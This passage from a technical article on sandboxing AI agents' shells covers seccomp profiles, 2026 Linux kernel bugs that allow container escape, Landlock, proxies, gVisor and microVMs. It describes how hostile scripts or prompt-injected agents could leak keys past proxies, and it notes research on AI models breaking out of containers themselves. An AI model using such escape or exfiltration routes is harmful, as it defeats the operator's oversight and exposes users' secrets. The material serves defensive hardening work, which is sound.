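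Only a corrected kernel removes the bug. On 27 May, Debian and Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 had one, but Ubuntu did not. Docker slightly overstates when it writes that for several days its engine was the only place where users could act without waiting for a new kernel. Its own advice includes blocking the faulty module from loading, which works wherever the module is not built into the kernel. But Docker's update was quick to apply and covered every container on a host without a reboot.

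### Writing an argument rule that holds

An argument rule reliably restricts an operation only if the profile also covers the other system calls that can perform it. On x86-64, a process can open a socket with `socket`, through io_uring or through the 32-bit `socketcall`. Leaving 32-bit programs out of the container image does not prevent the use of `socketcall`, because a 64-bit program can also make 32-bit calls.

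The architecture check described earlier solves this for most agents because it ends any process that makes a 32-bit call. The ordinary 64-bit interface has no `socketcall`, so a profile that rejects i386 calls and refuses io_uring can rely on its rule for `socket`. Docker could not reject i386 calls because its profile has to suit all its users, including people who run old games. An operator whose agent tests 32-bit software can keep a separate profile for that work.

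Listing an argument's permitted values is also safer than listing its forbidden ones. Docker blocked the socket address family for virtual machines and later `AF_ALG`, each with its own rule. It returned to a broader restriction in November 2026, almost ten years after Cormack's attempt.

Compatibility was part of the reason for the delay. Moby, the open-source project behind Docker, withdrew a rule blocking virtual-machine sockets from version 20.10 because it caused problems for existing users. A new agent profile has no existing users, so its author can start with the short list.

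### Other kernel bugs of 2026

CVE-2026-80521 is harder for a profile to guard against. The bug is in the code that cleans up after programs pass open files to each other through local sockets. According to The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026), Docker's and Kubernetes' default profiles permit local sockets, so a process in a container can reach the faulty code and gain root on the host.

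A profile for an agent's shell can hardly block local sockets. Python's `asyncio` library creates a pair for internal use, Node.js uses them to communicate with the programs it starts, and Codex's developers had to allow them again after a Rust code checker failed. A filter also can't identify the messages that carry open files. Programs send those with `sendmsg` or `sendmmsg`, which take the message as a pointer, which the filter can't follow, and blocking both calls would break the many programs that use them for ordinary data.

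The spreadsheet profile would have blocked exploits of this bug, since it allows neither `socket` nor `socketpair`, the call that creates two connected sockets at once. Anthropic's optional filter for Claude Code might have blocked them too, if it blocks both calls.

Kernel developers fixed the bug on 6 August. On 22 September, 47 days later, Ubuntu had still not shipped the fix, and the security company DepthFirst published a working attack on Ubuntu 26.04. Neither DepthFirst nor Ubuntu had published a workaround. Whittaker (2026) cautions in *Ubuntu Container Escape Vulnerability Gets Public Exploit Before Kernel Patch Arrives* that an attack written for one Ubuntu configuration does not automatically work on other distributions or kernels. An attacker also needs to run code on the machine first, but an agent that follows planted instructions may make that possible. By 28 October, OSV's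 *CVE-2026-80521* (2026) listed advisories from Red Hat, SUSE and two other distributions.

Several bugs related to Copy Fail also let a process change the page cache. Dirty Frag followed a week later, and one of its two flaws is in the kernel's code for IPsec, which encrypts network traffic. Fragnesia is in another part of the IPsec code. DirtyDecrypt is in the code for RxRPC, a protocol used mainly by the AFS network file system. It affects only distributions, such as Fedora and Arch Linux, that enable an optional feature.

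A minimal profile could probably have blocked the interfaces that these bugs need, although this is an inference from how the kernel normally works, not a published test. To set up IPsec, a process needs the capability to configure the network, which an ordinary user's process can get only in a new user namespace. It also needs a netlink protocol or a socket family that agents don't use. RxRPC has its own socket family. The rules that protect against Copy Fail and block new user namespaces would therefore cover these routes too. They might not be enough on a machine that already uses IPsec, where the code may be reachable without new configuration.

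Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* describes another bug, CVE-2026-72018, in the code for SMC, a way of connecting machines through shared memory that IBM developed for its mainframes. Few people had examined the code for SMC's mainframe variant because it did not run on ordinary x86 machines until recently. To exploit it, an attacker needs the capability to configure the network for the whole system, which a tool process should not have. If a tool process does have it, filtering by socket family alone is not enough, because since Linux 6.11 a program can also select SMC through the protocol argument of an ordinary internet socket. The earlier rule that permits only protocols 0 and 6 prevents this.

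A bug in `futex`, disclosed in July, also let an ordinary user become root. Threads use `futex` to wait for each other, and even the 48-call spreadsheet profile has to permit it. A stricter profile could check the second argument, which selects the operation, and permit only the common operations, but that protects only against bugs in the operations it blocks.

| Bug | Interface | Could a shell's profile refuse it? | Could the spreadsheet profile? |
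|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail | `AF_ALG` sockets | Yes | Yes |
| Dirty Frag (the IPsec flaw) and Fragnesia | IPsec | Probably | Probably |
| DirtyDecrypt | RxRPC | Probably | Probably |
| CVE-2026-72018 | SMC sockets | Yes, by family and protocol | Yes |
| CVE-2026-80521 | Local sockets | No | Yes |
| `futex` bug of July | `futex` | Only uncommon operations | Only uncommon operations |

The table lists bugs that made the news, so it cannot be used to estimate the share of all kernel bugs that a profile blocks. It is consistent with earlier research on derived profiles, in which filters helped mainly against bugs in rarely used interfaces.

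Operators need some other protection against bugs in common interfaces until a fixed kernel arrives. Kernel maintainer Sasha Levin proposed a "killswitch" that would let an administrator disable a single kernel function on a running machine. It would block the faulty function no matter which system call led to it. But disabling a function that every program needs would also stop the machine from working properly.

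### Harm through permitted calls

An attacker who wants the user's files may not need a kernel bug. Suppose a package manager reads its configuration file and connects to the package registry. A hostile install script reads the user's private key and connects to an attacker's server. The filter's record looks the same in both cases:

| Call | What the filter can read | What it cannot read |
|---|---|---|
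| `openat` | Call number 257, an address in memory, read-only mode | Which file |
| `connect` | Call number 42, a socket number, an address in memory, length 16 | Which server |
| `sendto` | Call number 44, a socket number, an address in memory, the length of the data | What the data is |

No change to the list of calls can block one of the two programs and allow the other. Refusing `connect` would stop both, which is the right choice for a task that needs no network.

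Landlock can restrict which files a process opens. The process lists the directories it may read or write, then asks the kernel to enforce the list on that process and its descendants. It can tighten the list later but not loosen it. A harness can give an install script access to the project directory and the system libraries but not to the directory that holds the private keys. The rules do not affect files that are already open.

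According to *Sandlock*, Landlock's network rules cover TCP ports but not UDP or ICMP, the protocol `ping` uses. A rule also can't be limited to one server, so permitting port 443 for the package registry permits it for every server. Version 6 of Landlock added limits on signals and on local sockets that have no file name. Sandlock refuses to start on a kernel with an older version, because it would otherwise give less protection than the user asked for.

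Namespaces can limit which files and networks the agent can reach. The harness can build a mount namespace that does not contain the user's home directory. A network namespace starts with no outside connection, and the harness can add a single route to a proxy. Hiding files can also stop the agent from getting other programs to act on its behalf. PackageKit, which installs software as root on many desktops, had a privilege-escalation bug in 2026 (CVE-2026-41651). Programs send it requests through a local socket, and a seccomp filter on the agent doesn't restrict what PackageKit then does. If the socket's file is missing from the agent's mount namespace, the agent can't use it to send a request.

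The proxy controls which servers the agent may reach. Many websites can share one IP address, so checking the address is not enough. Sandlock looks up the permitted names once at the start and keeps the results, so an attacker can't later redirect a permitted name to a different machine. Its proxy can also check the method, host and path of a web request, for example to permit downloads from a registry but not uploads. To check encrypted requests, the proxy has to decrypt them, which requires the sandboxed program to trust a certificate from the proxy.

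An attacker can get a secret past a proxy by encoding it in the address of a download request, or by sending it to a permitted service where the attacker also has an account. Rules for specific URL paths make this harder. A process that has never been able to read the secret cannot leak it by any route, so file rules matter even when the network rules are strict.

The other common kinds of harm need other mechanisms:

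| Harm | What helps | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting or spoiling project files | A temporary copy that the user can accept or discard | Bad changes that the user accepts |
| Changing a file that later runs outside the sandbox, such as a git hook | Read-only rules for such files | The project's own code, which the user may run later |
| Using up memory or starting too many processes | Control groups | Slowing down other work within the limits |
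| Sending a harmful request to a permitted service | Proxy rules and limited access keys | Anything that the key still allows |

Sandlock can discard file changes but cannot undo a network request. Its memory limit counts the address space a program requests through system calls, but misses some growth, such as growth of the main thread's stack. The paper describes this as adequate for a program that uses too much memory by accident, but recommends control groups against a deliberate attack.

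Landlock, AppArmor and namespaces all run in the same kernel that handles the agent's system calls. The Copy Fail kernel bug let a process alter files it only had permission to read, so a Landlock rule that forbade writing would not have prevented it. A filter that stops the agent from reaching faulty kernel code therefore also protects the file and network rules.

### The dispute over containers

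DepthFirst concluded from CVE-2026-80521 that "containers are no longer a security boundary" and advised operators to move untrusted work to microVMs. A microVM is a small virtual machine that has its own kernel and only a few virtual devices, so it starts quickly. The company argues that AI has made kernel bugs so easy to find and exploit that operators should stop relying on a shared kernel.

DepthFirst and XBOW, whose system found CVE-2026-72018, both sell AI-based security tools and benefit from stories about AI finding dangerous bugs. DepthFirst counts 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities published between the start of 2026 and September, but this is weak evidence of the risk to containers. Kernel developers assign a vulnerability number to almost any fix that might affect security, and many of those fixes concern hardware drivers or file systems that a container can't reach.

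The working attacks are better evidence. DepthFirst won a place in Google's programme for kernel attacks with CVE-2026-80521 on 24 July. When it reported the bug in August, it learned that a researcher at OpenAI had already found it independently. The team that reported DirtyDecrypt was also told that someone else had already found the bug. If several people find the same bugs within weeks, an attacker may well find them too. A published fix can also help an attacker before distributions deliver it to users. For Dirty Frag, a researcher read the public fix, recognised the security problem and wrote an attack before the planned announcement.

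*Do Containers Still Contain?* makes a more moderate argument. Security specialists have always considered containers weaker than virtual machines because the Linux kernel is so large. Writing a container escape used to take a skilled person a good deal of time, but language models now do part of that work. On this view, "no longer a boundary" exaggerates how strong containers used to be, but the advice for untrusted code is sound.

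Researchers also test whether AI models can break out of containers by themselves, so the operator of a capable model has to consider that an attacker could be the model itself or someone who plants instructions for it.

A filter is less likely to stop an attacker who has more kernel bugs to try. Suppose it blocks each usable bug with a probability of 60%, independently of the others. The chance that it blocks every bug the attacker has is 60% for one bug, about 22% (0.6³) for three, and 0.6% for ten. Real bugs are not independent, because several can share one interface, as the `AF_ALG` and io_uring bugs do. But a filter that was a reasonable main defence when usable bugs were rare becomes a poor one when an attacker can choose among many.

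That is a reason to combine a filter with other protections rather than drop it. Even Edera's *The Shared Kernel Is the Real Problem in Container Security* recommends removing broad categories of system calls and blocking `unshare`. Edera sells stronger isolation for containers and would gain from dismissing filters, so its endorsement carries some weight. Edera adds that no container control can restore isolation once an attacker has taken over the shared kernel. Docker likewise presents seccomp, AppArmor and SELinux as layers that cover each other's gaps, though it has an interest in people continuing to use containers.

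Virtual machines have bugs too. Ed Woodruff, a security engineer quoted by Cybernews, points out that one researcher, Hyunwoo Kim, has found four vulnerabilities in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. The finder of a critical KVM bug received a $250,000 reward. Woodruff still considers virtual machines the stronger boundary, because the Linux kernel as a whole contains orders of magnitude more vulnerabilities.

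### gVisor and microVMs

gVisor and microVMs both put another layer between the agent and the host's kernel. When a tool process opens a local socket under gVisor, gVisor's own code normally handles the call instead of the host's kernel, so the bug in the host's local-socket code would be out of reach. An attacker would first have to take over gVisor and then attack the host through the smaller set of calls that gVisor makes.

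In a microVM, the agent uses the virtual machine's own ordinary Linux kernel. A bug such as Copy Fail can still give an attacker root there, but the virtual machine has its own page cache, so the host's files don't change. To reach the host, the attacker needs another bug in KVM or in the program that provides the virtual devices, such as Firecracker. Kata Containers uses microVMs to run ordinary container images.

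| | Container with a minimal profile | gVisor | Firecracker microVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host kernel code that the agent can reach | Everything behind the permitted calls | Directly very little. Through gVisor, the code behind gVisor's own calls | KVM. Through Firecracker, the code behind Firecracker's own calls |
| Start-up time | About 300 ms for Docker without root | About 200 ms | About 100 ms |
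| Compatibility | Programs fail if they need a refused call | Some build tools fail or run slowly | Runs ordinary Linux programs, but the host must support KVM |

The start-up times are rough figures from *Sandlock*, a paper by developers of a competing tool. *Sandlock* measured Docker and the developers' own tool but did not test gVisor or Firecracker. The same comparison lists about 30 milliseconds for bubblewrap.

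Start-up time matters more when the harness starts new sandboxes often. If each of a session's 200 commands gets its own microVM, start-up takes about 20 seconds in total, compared with 1.2 seconds for Sandlock at 6 milliseconds each. If all the commands share one microVM, start-up takes only 100 milliseconds in total. But then a hostile command can affect later ones by changing files or leaving processes running, so the harness may need to start a fresh microVM for each task.

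gVisor's compatibility problems come from its having to imitate Linux. Build tools can depend on details of a system call that gVisor handles differently, and a build that makes millions of calls pays gVisor's extra cost on each one. A microVM avoids this because it runs a real Linux kernel. Its requirements are on the host's side: hardware virtualisation, permission to use it and a prepared disk image. Many rented cloud servers are virtual machines themselves and don't let their users start further ones inside.

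Neither design prevents harm done through permitted calls. If the operator shares a directory of private keys with a microVM and gives it an open network connection, a script can send the keys out as easily as it could from a container. Both designs therefore still need the file and proxy rules.

gVisor and Firecracker also install seccomp filters on their own processes, so an attacker who takes over one of them can make only a few kinds of system call to the host. These filters can be much stricter than one for an agent's shell, because each covers a single known program. An operator can still filter the agent's commands inside a microVM. This leaves fewer guest kernel bugs for an attacker who needs root in the virtual machine before attacking its devices.
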